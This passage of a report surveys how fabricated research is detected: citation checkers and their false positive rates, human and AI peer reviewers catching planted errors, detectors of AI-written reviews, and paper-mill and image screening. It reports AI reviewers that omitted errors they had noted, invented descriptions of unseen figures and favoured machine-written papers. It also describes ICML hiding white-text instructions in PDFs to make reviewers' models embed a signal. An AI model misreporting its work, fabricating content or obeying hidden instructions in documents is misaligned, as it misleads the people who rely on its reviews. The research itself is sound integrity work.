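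Large scans also suggest that false positive rates can be much lower. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000, or 1.3%, so it can't have wrongly flagged half of the genuine ones. Xu and colleagues' checker flagged 0.1% of citations, but of the 2,530 it flagged, 1,301 were valid references and 490 pointed to websites, software and other non-academic sources.

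It is harder to know what such cautious checkers miss. Xu and colleagues examined 400 citations that their checker had passed and found nothing wrong. But the error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would mean more than 16,000 misses in 2.2 million citations.

### How a phantom rate of 17% fell to 0.14%

İlter's withdrawn finding shows how much damage the early steps can do. The first version of the audit, from January 2026, extracted 5,514 citations from PDFs of survey papers about language models and classified 939 of them (17.0%) as phantoms. In the November version, İlter traced each of the 939 to the authors' source files, where the references are in clean text:

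- 652 were references to real works that an automatic check could now verify.
- 208 matched no reference at all, and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines.
- 42 were real works with a wrong identifier, non-academic sources, or references that the audit had not been able to check.
- İlter reviewed the remaining 37 by hand, and none was a fabrication.

The first version reported 154 citations as broken links, 116 of them because the DOI had been joined to the text after it. Its software also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, including three of the four that contained fabrications.

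The new audit found 9,281 references in the source files and verified 8,645 of them automatically. It treated a failed lookup as "not checked" instead of "not found", so an offline database could not make a reference look fake. After setting aside non-academic sources and real works with faulty identifiers, İlter had 326 references to review, and 13 of them were fabricated.

Even with clean text, the automatic check was poor at finding these 13 fabricated references. It classed 49 references as either not found or carrying another work's identifier, and only five of those were fabricated. It classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real papers. An editor who looked only at the 49 would have had a detection rate of 38% and a precision of 10%.

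Nine of the 13 were chimeric. One cited Self-Refine, a real paper, with its correct arXiv number but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title, so anyone who follows the number finds a real paper with nearly the same title. Comparing authors flagged 67 references, but only four were fabricated, two of them chimeric. Five of the other chimeric references had titles so altered that the search no longer found the originals, which left no authors to compare. İlter had to read the entries to catch them. One person made all the judgements, and 13 cases are too few to estimate how common each kind is.

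The computing education audit found a similar pattern in a different set of papers. The team narrowed 113,588 references to 464 candidates whose listed authors looked wrong or whose titles did not turn up in a search. They then searched for all 464 by hand and confirmed 30 (6.5%) as fabricated. Thirteen were entirely invented, and the other 17 had a real title with at least some false authors. One of them cited "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" with the right conference and DOI, but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it. A checker that looked only at titles and identifiers would have passed it. The 30 are a minimum, since the team counted only references with demonstrably false details and did not check every reference from outside the field.

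One way to avoid reading PDFs is to change what authors submit. Spinellis (2026), in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, suggests that each paper include a machine-readable copy of the official DOI record for every cited work that has one. Software could compare these copies with the registry and then compare the printed references with the copies. This should catch a wrong author list next to a correct DOI. The method would not cover works without DOIs, which are common in machine learning. In one set of 1,036 genuine references, mostly to papers at leading machine learning conferences, only 46% had a DOI. Spinellis also doubts that fixing references is worth the effort, and would prefer papers to cite fewer works.

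### Asking a language model

Another option is to give each reference to a language model and ask whether it is real. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models this way on 100 references, half of them valid. Even with web search switched on, the models were right only 38% of the time on average, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The references came from the team's own audit, so the valid ones may have been unusually difficult, but the result is still very poor.

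Newer models do better. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a range of checkers on 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error. The detection and false positive rates below are the paper's, from the main public part of the test. The last column applies those rates to a set in which 0.3% of references are fake.

| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at 0.3% prevalence |
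|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 91% | 15% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 0.6% |
| bibtex-updater (fixed rules) | 82% | 5% | 4.6% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 7.5% |

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases increased its false positive rate. The model tended to flag a reference when one database had no record of it, although any single database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or if its details contradict a record, and sending the rest to a person.

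The last row of the table shows a better way to use a model: a program with fixed rules settles the clear cases, and the model investigates only the uncertain ones. But Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they regard the results in the bottom two rows as an upper limit. Also, most of the fakes were artificial, made by altering real references or asking a model to invent some.

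Models without search have particular trouble with recent papers. On references to work from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41% to 76%, apparently because it treated anything unfamiliar as fake. The two newest Anthropic models in the test hardly got worse, though they may have seen the papers in training. Recent references matter most because models tend to invent recent work. In Xu and colleagues' data, 28% of generated references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025.

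These rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. Rewording the prompt changed the same model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so a conference can't assume a published rate will hold for its own version of the checker.

Fixed rules alone outperform rules combined with a model if a wrong venue or a missing author doesn't count as a fabrication. On a benchmark of physics citations, some with altered details and some entirely invented, *CiteCheck* (2026) classified 88.9% correctly, 5.7 percentage points more than the best general model. But accuracy on such a benchmark is a poor guide to how many false alarms an editor would face, because genuine references make up a much larger share of a real reference list than of the benchmark.

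### Why people are the expensive part

Running a checker costs little. Russinovich and colleagues spent about $0.04 per paper in one scan of a whole conference. At that price, checking all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would have cost less than $900.

Confirming the flags takes the most time. If a person needs five minutes per flag, finding one invalid citation takes 17 minutes at the precision Xu and colleagues achieved, and nearly 15 hours if only one flag in 175 is correct. Five minutes may be optimistic. Xu and colleagues' 16 checkers needed about a month for 2,530 flags, which would be roughly an hour per flag if they worked full time, though they checked each citation at least twice.

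Confirming that a cited paper does not exist is slow, because someone who can't find it still has to try other spellings, the publisher's site and the contents of the journal issue. *Nature*'s reporters did this for the 100 most suspicious of more than 4,000 publications that Grounded AI, a company that sells a citation checker, had scanned for them. They confirmed an invalid reference in 65 and found that the suspicious references in 22 were genuine. They could not settle the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

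Maxim Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem in his audit of biomedical papers. His team combined several automatic checks with human review and reached 91% accuracy. If this means that 91% of its flags were right, about 360 of the 4,046 references it reported as fabricated were real.

Institutions can't skip this step and reject whatever the software flags. Kim and colleagues describe a flag as an accusation against a named author, and most such accusations would be wrong. Authors are the easiest people to ask, because they should have the cited paper and can send a link or a copy. This is a good reason to run the check during submission and show authors the results before an editor sees them, as *Testing Our Foundations* recommends. Honest authors would fix their mistakes, and paper mills would gain little because they can already run a free checker.

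### Who runs the checks

Conferences have published the most about their checks. In a retrospective on its 2026 review process, ICLR said its system had a "significant false positive rate", flagging, for example, papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated. Senior reviewers looked at the flagged references, then the programme chairs checked them all again, so at least three people saw each affected paper. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed fake and let authors appeal.

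ICLR has not published how many papers it rejected for fake citations, and its chairs declined to tell Naddaf and Quill. Around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. The conference desk-rejected 779 submissions for violations of all kinds, so fewer than 779 must have had confirmed fakes, unless authors withdrew some first.

ACL, the language-processing conference, ran its citation check on the final versions of papers it had already accepted for 2026. Experts checked every flag, and the chairs rejected more than 100 papers, whose authors can resubmit them through the normal process. ACL did not say how many flags were wrong. It did say that reviewers had spotted many non-existent references earlier in the process.

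Frontiers' own tool flags possible reference problems in around 5% of manuscripts, but the publisher's head of research integrity, Elena Vicario, told Naddaf and Quill that not all of these are real. By April 2026, IOP Publishing was using Grounded AI's checker on submissions to all of its own journals. In July its head of research integrity named another tool, Alchemist Review, and said that the checks still rely on people to verify the results (Eggleton, 2026, *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here's how we're tackling it*). Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley all told *Nature* that they check references during screening and editing, as *The Lancet* does. Yet *Nature*'s reporters found more than five publications from each of these five publishers with references they could not validate.

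Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published ones, then checks those by hand. In January 2026 she rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions because of fake references.

Preprint servers seem to be further behind. Tay reports that arXiv may ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, such as hallucinated references. But someone has to find those references first, and arXiv's moderators do not systematically audit reference lists.

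None of these institutions has published a detection rate or a false positive rate for its own checks. The closest evidence comes from Joe Shockman, the head of Grounded AI, who told *Nature* that his company's tool flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published work. This suggests that publishers stop most of them, but Shockman sells the tool, and journals also reject many of these papers for other reasons.

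## What human and AI reviewers catch when a whole study is invented

If an invented study cites only real papers, a citation checker has no fake references to find, and the journal depends on its reviewers to notice that the experiment never took place. Journals rarely learn which of their published studies were invented, so researchers have tested reviewers by planting errors in real papers, submitting hoaxes, and asking them to judge studies that a language model made up.

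### Planted errors and hoax papers

The best-known experiments come from the *BMJ*. In the 1998 experiment mentioned earlier, by Fiona Godlee and two colleagues, reviewers typically found two of the eight planted errors. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, an overview of research. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers did not help, and neither did asking reviewers to sign their reports.

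The journal later tried training its reviewers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial in which 607 reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average, they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper, so these averages are fairly precise. Training made little difference. A Cochrane review of 10 studies similarly concludes that training may improve error detection slightly.

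Most journals use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each independently found 30% of the errors, together they would find about 66% (1 − 0.7³). A real panel would probably do worse, because reviewers tend to notice the same things. The reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject the paper.

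In a hoax that came closer to a wholly invented study, John Bohannon, a reporter for *Science*, sent fake papers by fictitious authors to 304 open-access journals in 2013. By the time his article went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). The other 49 were still considering it or seemed to be defunct, so the acceptance rate among journals that reached a decision was 62%. This rate is a poor guide to journals in general, because 137 of the 304 were on a list of possible predatory publishers, which take authors' fees and do little checking. Bohannon also left out subscription journals, so the rate can't be compared with theirs.

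Most of the journals decided without any peer review. BMJ (2013) reported that reviewers recognised the flaws in only 36 of the 304 submissions, and that editors accepted 16 of those 36 anyway.

### Studies invented by a language model

Bohannon's papers had flaws for reviewers to find, but a language model asked for a study will try to write a sound one. *Evaluating science* (Shcherbiak, Habibnia et al., 2024) tested whether reviewers at a 2023 conference on judgement and decision-making in Vienna could recognise such studies. The team had ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) write abstracts for 20 invented studies, each in a different subfield. The 217 participating reviewers each agreed to read one of these and three real submissions from their own area of expertise. They rated every abstract from 0 to 10 for quality and for the likelihood that AI had written it.

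The human reviewers rated the invented abstracts about four points higher than the real ones for likely AI authorship and nearly three points lower for quality. GPT-4's ratings on the same questions showed no significant difference on either scale.

This result is encouraging for human reviewers, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The reviewers knew that one of their four abstracts came from AI, and the form asked them about it for each one. At a real conference the share might be far lower, and nobody would ask. The abstracts also came straight from one simple prompt to a model from early 2023, and newer models write much better. Even under these conditions, two reviewers of the same abstract often disagreed about its quality, with a correlation of only 0.38 between their scores.

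In a later and much smaller experiment, Öztürk and colleagues in Turkey and Qatar showed reviewers a whole manuscript (summarised in Sharma's *Artificial Intelligence as Author*, 2025). They had GPT-4o invent a dataset of nearly 1,000 patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, analyse it, and write a paper of about 1,500 words on what predicted survival. The model also revised the paper to satisfy a reporting checklist. Fourteen experienced reviewers then assessed the manuscript, first as if they were the journal's editors and then as peer reviewers.

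Eleven of the 14 did not recognise the paper as AI-generated, although the team had warned them that it might be. As editors, six rejected it, six sent it out for review and two accepted it outright. As reviewers, six recommended rejection, four asked for major revisions and four for minor ones.

With only 14 reviewers, the true share who would miss the fabrication could be anywhere from about half to 95%. They all read the same manuscript, so a better or worse fake could have produced a very different figure. The rejections are hard to interpret because the summary mentions no genuine paper for comparison, and six of 14 reviewers might also have rejected a real study of this size and kind. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

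The reviewers who did recognise the paper mentioned template-like phrasing, repetitive language, a superficial discussion and oddly formatted statistics. A real study written up by the same chatbot would have had the same faults, so reviewers could not use them to tell whether the patients existed.

Neither experiment can separate the ability to spot AI writing from the ability to spot false findings, because every AI-written text was also an invented study. Outside experiments, a fraudster can write up invented results without a model, and many honest researchers use one to improve their English. As this honest use grows, reviewers can infer less from a paper's style. Software that detects AI text has the same limitation because it assesses only the writing, though GPTZero's detector picked out the AI-written abstracts in Vienna even better than the human reviewers did.

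### Why invented data gets through

Reviewers mostly judge whether a study is plausible. They ask whether the method suits the question, whether the sample is big enough and whether the results fit with earlier work. A model trained on thousands of medical papers can supply believable answers to all three questions. The patient files or laboratory records that would show whether the study took place usually stay with the authors.

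*(Errors in statistical tests)3* adds that reviewers would not realistically have time to check the analysis even if they had the data. In its example, a typical review is unlikely to catch a relative risk (how much more likely an outcome is in one group than in another) reported as 1.70 when the true figure is 1.07. A study may report dozens of such estimates, and any of them could end up in a later policy analysis.

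Reviewers would therefore probably catch a well-made invented study less often than they catch planted errors. They could find the biased randomisation in the *BMJ* papers because it was described in the text. Someone who invents a trial can describe perfect randomisation, and may produce a paper with fewer visible flaws than a real one, in which patients drop out and measurements go missing. Reviewers may still reject the invented trial because it is dull or too small, without noticing that it is fabricated.

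### AI reviewers as extra readers

AI reviewers don't usually have the raw data either, but they have time to recalculate every percentage and look up every cited paper. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test by Liu and Shah in which language models found the planted error in seven of 13 computer science papers. Larger tests since then have given very uneven results.

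*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could find errors planted in papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers had a model rewrite passages so that one of a paper's main claims no longer held, producing 713 altered papers. Five AI models then ranked the passages most likely to contain a serious error. The best, GPT-5, included the passage with the planted error in its first three suggestions in 19.2% of cases and in its first ten in 39.1%. A person checking all ten would read about 26 passages for each planted error found, though some of the other passages may have contained real errors.

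The detection rate can be lower when the AI has to report the error in an ordinary review. *ProReviewer* (2026) tests this on 115 papers with one logical error each. The AI reviewer it introduces, also called ProReviewer, caught 27% of the errors, compared with 15% to 21% for three others that ran on a much larger model. It had recorded some of the missed errors in its working notes but left them out of the review.

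In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Two older models with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of them. Telling the models to check numbers and figures against the text raised this to 22.2%. The models also gave clearly rejected papers average scores of 7 or more out of 10, compared with 3.4 from human reviewers. Half of the reviews written without access to a paper's figures described the figures anyway, so an AI reviewer can add fabrications of its own.

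Newer models do much better. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The researchers planted 357 errors, which ranged from a small discrepancy between the abstract and the main text to percentages that add up to more than 100. Some reviewers received a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others received nearly a thousand lines of instructions. The table shows the share of errors that some of the reviewers caught.

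| AI reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical (several models plus checking tools) | 70.6% | 76.7% |
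| OpenReviewer-8B (small model trained on reviews) | 1.1% | 1.7% |

With the same short prompt, the best of the three leading models caught more than five times as many errors as the worst. The instructions mattered almost as much. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with the short prompt and 61.0% with the detailed one. It wrote 21 scripts to check the papers' calculations when given the detailed prompt but none when given the short one, although it had the same tools both times.

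Some of the planted errors misrepresented a real cited paper, which citation checkers can't detect. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 46.7% of these errors, and no other reviewer caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical always retrieves the cited paper and compares it with the claim. Claude Code could have done the same but never fetched a paper. In machine learning, Skepthical had no such lead, probably because the models already knew much of the literature. In both fields, every reviewer missed at least 40% of these errors.

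All these figures are higher than the roughly 30% of errors that *BMJ* reviewers caught, but the two can't be compared directly. The *BMJ* errors were weaknesses in trial design, which take judgement to recognise, whereas Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately chose errors with a clear right answer. The sample of papers is small, and other language models decided whether each review had caught the error, with people checking those decisions for only one paper. The team also built Skepthical. Still, the gap between GPT-5.5 and the older models in the other tests is too big for these problems to explain entirely.

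False alarms were rarer than with citation checkers. The team ran each reviewer on the unaltered papers and measured what share of its flags were clearly wrong. Skepthical's share was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning, while the three models with detailed instructions ranged from 3.4% to 22.7%. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems.

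These percentages are shares of flags, and the share of genuine papers that would come under suspicion would be much higher. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three of those flags were clearly wrong. Ordinary papers are full of small mistakes and debatable claims. An editor can use such a list to ask for corrections, but a paper with seven flags is no more likely than average to be invented.

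An invented study also wouldn't necessarily get more flags than a real one. Planted errors are detectable because they clash with something else, such as a table that still gives the original number, and Alharbi deliberately left such contradicting evidence in each manuscript. An invented study has no original number for the false one to contradict. AI reviewers should be good at catching careless fabrications, in which the totals don't add up or the text contradicts a table, but they would find little in a consistent one. Skepthical is also open to the public, so paper mills can use it to remove inconsistencies before they submit.

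### How AI reviewers score machine-written papers

An AI reviewer that scores papers could make matters worse if it prefers machine-written work. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this preference using 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and 100 more that models wrote on the same topics. Because running the experiments would have cost too much, the models predicted the results. The team capped each predicted improvement over earlier methods at the improvement reported in the matching human paper. The study was about fairness to human authors, but its machine-written papers were in effect 100 studies with invented results.

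In the updated version of the study, all three AI reviewers scored the machine-written papers higher on average than the human ones, by only 0.14 to 0.33 points on a ten-point scale. Many papers scored close to the acceptance threshold of 6, so the effect on acceptance was larger. GPT-5.5 accepted 56% of the machine-written papers and 47% of the human ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 71% and 47%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 71% and 49%.

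Style may be part of the reason. When a model rewrote 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the reported results, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science also compared 15 pairs of papers without knowing who had written them. They chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the machine-written one 33.3% of the time. This probably exaggerates the difference between people and AI reviewers, because the team had picked the pairs in which the AI most strongly favoured the machine-written paper. People, too, judged the paper with invented results to be stronger in a third of their comparisons, though they had not been asked to look for such results.

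AI reviewers can also accept papers that are fabricated throughout. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), they accepted up to 18% of such papers, often after flagging integrity problems in them.

These results are evidence against letting an AI reviewer decide which papers to accept, but not against using one to list possible errors for a person to check. Conferences have so far used AI reviewers more for the second purpose. AAAI, a large AI conference, added AI-written reviews to the human ones for its 2026 edition. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors, reviewers and committee members generally found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to human reviews for technical accuracy. They complained that the AI misread some equations and tables, struggled to tell important problems from trivial ones, and wrote too much. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference,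 provided free use of its models for the pilot. These opinions don't measure how well the AI detects problems, since authors can find a review helpful without knowing what it missed.

In 2025, ICLR used AI more modestly, to give reviewers feedback on their own reviews. Li and colleagues cite a randomised study of 20,000 reviews which found that the feedback made the reviews clearer and easier to act on.

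### Reviews secretly written by AI

Many reviewers already use AI without waiting for an official pilot. Submissions to ICLR rose from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that Pangram ran its AI-text detector on 75,800 of the 2026 reviews and flagged 21% as entirely AI-generated. If those roughly 15,900 reviews were spread at random, around 60% of submissions received at least one.

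Such a review doesn't necessarily miss more errors than a hurried person would have. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 caught more than 60% of the errors with a one-sentence prompt, which is probably what a hurried reviewer would use. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about 12% with the same prompt. The editor doesn't know which model the reviewer used, or even that the reviewer used one. Two reviews that seem to come from independent experts may also come from the same model and miss the same errors.

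How reliable the 21% figure is depends partly on whether a detector can tell polished reviews from generated ones, because ICLR let reviewers use a model to polish their own writing but not to produce the content of the review. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 50,000 reviews. They started with human reviews from 2013 to 2017, before ChatGPT existed, then had models polish them, expand their main points into new reviews, or write reviews from scratch.

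| Detector | Fully AI-written reviews flagged as AI | Polished human reviews flagged as AI | Untouched human reviews flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.3% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 95.8% | 3.4% | 1% |

Both detectors are very good at recognising reviews that a model wrote from scratch. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, had instead found single reviews hard to identify after testing 18 detectors on 788,984 AI-written reviews. Saha and colleagues think the newest commercial products have improved a lot. The best free detector they tested caught only 70% of the fully AI-written reviews.

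The problem is the polished reviews, which the rules allow. Suppose that Pangram performed at ICLR as it did in this test, and that every reviewer who wrote their own review then had a model polish it. The true share of AI-written reviews would be about 19%, so polishing could explain little of the 21% that were flagged. But about 1,900 of the 15,900 flags, or roughly one in eight, would be wrong. A conference could rely on the overall estimate, but it could accuse many innocent people if it acted on each flag.

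The error rate could also be higher in practice. Detectors flag edited reviews significantly more often when reviewers upload the paper along with their draft or forget to tell the model to preserve the content. The old human reviews may have been in the detectors' training data, which would make the results for untouched reviews look too good. Some reviewers also read the paper, write down their main criticisms and have a model turn them into a full review, which breaks ICLR's rule. Saha and colleagues regard these as mixed reviews and suspect that Pangram's estimate includes some of them.

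To detect AI-written reviews, ICML 2026 used a method that doesn't depend on writing style. The organisers hid instructions in the PDFs they sent to reviewers, using white text on a white page. A model given the PDF would read the instructions and work a hidden signal into its review. The organisers could then search for the signal while keeping the chance of even one false accusation across the whole conference very low. The method shouldn't flag reviewers who use a model only to polish their own text, because the model never sees the PDF. It can catch a reviewer only if they give the model the PDF with the hidden text intact and the model follows the instructions.

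## Screening for paper mills, forged images and invented data

A reviewer who reads one manuscript has little chance of noticing that a plausible, consistent study never took place. Publishers receive thousands of manuscripts and can compare them, which helps them detect paper mills, because mills produce papers in bulk and reuse sentences, images, email accounts and friendly reviewers. Their papers therefore resemble one another in ways that genuine papers usually don't. Most screening software looks for these resemblances and doesn't test whether the experiment happened.

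*Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a consultancy's report commissioned by STM, the publishers' trade association, describes when the checks take place. Software examines email addresses, references, text and images at submission. Publishers then monitor the peer review for signs of manipulation. Some check the paper again after the editor decides to accept it but before telling the authors, since it may have changed during revision. The report draws on interviews with 18 people at 13 publishing organisations, so it is better evidence of what publishers do than of how well the checks work.

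### Odd phrases, repeated submissions and shared accounts

In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac and two colleagues described "tortured phrases", clumsy substitutes for standard scientific terms. They appear when someone runs copied text through paraphrasing software that replaces words with synonyms, even inside technical terms. Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature introduces new tool to detect non-standard phrases in scholarly submissions* gives the example of "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Springer Nature's software looks for such phrases, and the publisher withdraws manuscripts containing several. False alarms should be rare because hardly anyone writes such phrases by accident, but the announcement gives no error rates.

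Screening for tortured phrases is losing its value because language models know the standard terms. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, had models rewrite published papers into three new ones. None contained a tortured phrase or triggered a warning from a leading plagiarism checker. Such software compares wording, so it can miss a paper that repeats someone else's analysis in new sentences. This was a very small test, and the team does not suggest that the papers would have got past a careful editor.

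Mills also send the same manuscript to several journals at once. A journal can't detect this alone because submissions are confidential. The STM Integrity Hub, a screening service that publishers share, compares manuscripts across publishers while keeping their contents private. By May 2024, 12 publishers were using this check on 35,000 manuscripts a month, of which about 1%, or roughly 350, were duplicates, according to *A community-driven boost for research integrity*. Some may have come from impatient but honest authors rather than mills, and the check can't find a second copy at a publisher that doesn't take part.

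Publishers also check the people involved. More than 7,000 journals collect ORCIDs (permanent identifiers for researchers), and some publishers require an institutional email address. These checks make it harder to invent an author, but many of a mill's customers are real researchers with real addresses, who will pass. Patterns across papers are more useful, such as a group of authors who have no other connection to each other, but any one journal may contain only a small part of the pattern. Dominy, in a series of articles on fraud in science, describes a mill that placed 120 fake papers in 56 journals over ten years. That is an average of about two per journal, too few for an editor to notice anything.

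Publishers have also begun to screen reviewers and editors. IOP Publishing built a tool that compares each reviewer's report with earlier ones, partly to find "review mills", which Holst's *New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews* (2026) describes as organisations that churn out fake reviews. JournalMetrics (2026) reports that the tool processed about half a million reports and found that nearly 2,500, or 0.5%, shared at least 60% of their content with another. Some were identical reports under different reviewers' names. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026) describes a tool that searches publication records. It found that editors at two publishers had handled over 10,000 papers by people they had previously worked with, in breach of the journals' own rules. The number suggests that nobody was enforcing the rules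 consistently, though a past collaboration between an editor and an author is not evidence of a mill.

### The screen of 2.6 million cancer papers

Many paper mills reuse templates, changing the gene or cancer type but keeping the surrounding sentences. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a model to recognise such papers. They used 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database tags as paper-mill products, and 2,202 papers that they presumed to be genuine.

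The model was BERT, a small language model by current standards. The team gave it only titles and abstracts, because full texts are often behind paywalls. It estimated the probability that each sentence came from a mill paper, and flagged a paper if the average over all its sentences was above a threshold. The team set the threshold to keep false alarms low, then tested the model on papers that had not been used to train it.

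| Test papers | Mill papers flagged | Presumed genuine papers flagged | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch papers and controls | 239 of 276 | 12 of 275 | 87% | 4.4% |
| Papers listed by image sleuths, and controls | 2,698 of 3,094 | 27 of 3,100 | 87% | 0.9% |

The model also flagged 72% of 873 papers that other researchers had criticised for using wrong or unverifiable cell lines and genetic sequences. It had no information about those errors, so this is some evidence that it detects problem papers beyond those that journals retract.

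The team then screened 2,647,471 original cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and the model flagged 261,245 of them (9.9%). The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% by the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, it passed 10% in 2022. The model flagged 22% of papers on gastric cancer, but less than 2% of those in areas such as epidemiology and end-of-life care, where a template and a few stock images would be less useful. It flagged around 10% of the cancer papers from each of the three largest publishers, Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley.

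How many of these papers really came from mills depends mostly on the false positive rate. If *Q* is the share of papers flagged, then *Q* = *P* × *D* + (1 − *P*) × *F*, and so the prevalence is

*P* = (*Q* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*).

If the false positive rate is 4.4%, as in the first test, prevalence is 6.7% and precision is about 59%. If it is 0.9%, as in the second test, prevalence is 10.4% and precision is 92%. Scancar and colleagues assumed a prevalence of 10% and estimated that around 30% of the flags were false, which would be about 78,000 papers.

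The true uncertainty is larger, because the presumed genuine papers were easy to classify. A third came from Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian institutions, a third from four prestigious journals including *Cell*, and 28% were highly cited papers from Taiwan. Only 101 had authors at Chinese institutions, and all of those were from the four prestigious journals. An ordinary, honest paper from a Chinese hospital about a molecule in liver cancer probably looks much more like a mill paper than any of these. The model flagged 36% of all Chinese cancer papers and 2% of American ones, and Chinese papers make up two-thirds of all flagged papers. If it wrongly flags even 10% of ordinary Chinese papers, the estimates above are too high.

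Scancar and colleagues argue that the model is not simply detecting Chinese authors' style, because 90% of the mill papers it missed came from China, compared with 47% of the test papers overall. But half of the test papers were controls, and few of those were Chinese, so Chinese authors must have written roughly nine in ten of the mill papers in the test. China's share of the misses is therefore about what one would expect whether or not the model is biased. A better test, which the team suggests for future work, would use ordinary Chinese papers checked by hand.

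A flag on an individual paper is a reason to look more closely. Nobody can see which features of the text triggered it. The paper may be a mill product, a genuine paper that a mill copied, or the work of an honest author who imitated published abstracts. The training labels are also uncertain, because they depend on how Retraction Watch staff read retraction notices of very uneven quality.

Three journals at a large publisher are testing the model on submissions. Staff make the final decisions and never reject a paper on the model's result alone. They don't tell authors when the model flags a paper, so that mills can't learn how to avoid being flagged.

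The model will still become outdated. The number of papers it flagged fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible explanations: publishers are stopping more mill papers, mills have used AI to help them move to new templates, or PubMed has not finished listing recent papers. If mills have changed their templates, the model, which was trained mainly on papers from 2013 to 2023, will miss more and more of their work, and readers could mistake the falling count for a decline in mill papers.

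### Copied and generated images

In laboratory biology, pictures of cells, tissue and gels are data. Elisabeth Bik, who is well known for finding manipulated images, calls them "proof that the experiment happened" in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*. Paper mills often reuse the same picture in papers about different experiments, so image-checking software compares the figures in a manuscript with one another and with published ones. Wiley's submission system includes one such program, Imagetwin. According to Information Today Europe's *Wiley strengthens its research integrity efforts for images*, Imagetwin has a database of over 150 million academic images and has screened more than 500,000 manuscripts.

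Software can detect a reused image by matching it to the original, but an AI-generated image has no original, so the software has to find something wrong in the image itself. Bik said that Imagetwin and a similar program, Proofig, "have trouble" with AI-generated images, which they may miss or flag with low confidence. The programs may also flag low-contrast images from older papers that are probably genuine. By the time a paper is published, compression has removed much of the fine detail that could distinguish a photograph from a generated image.

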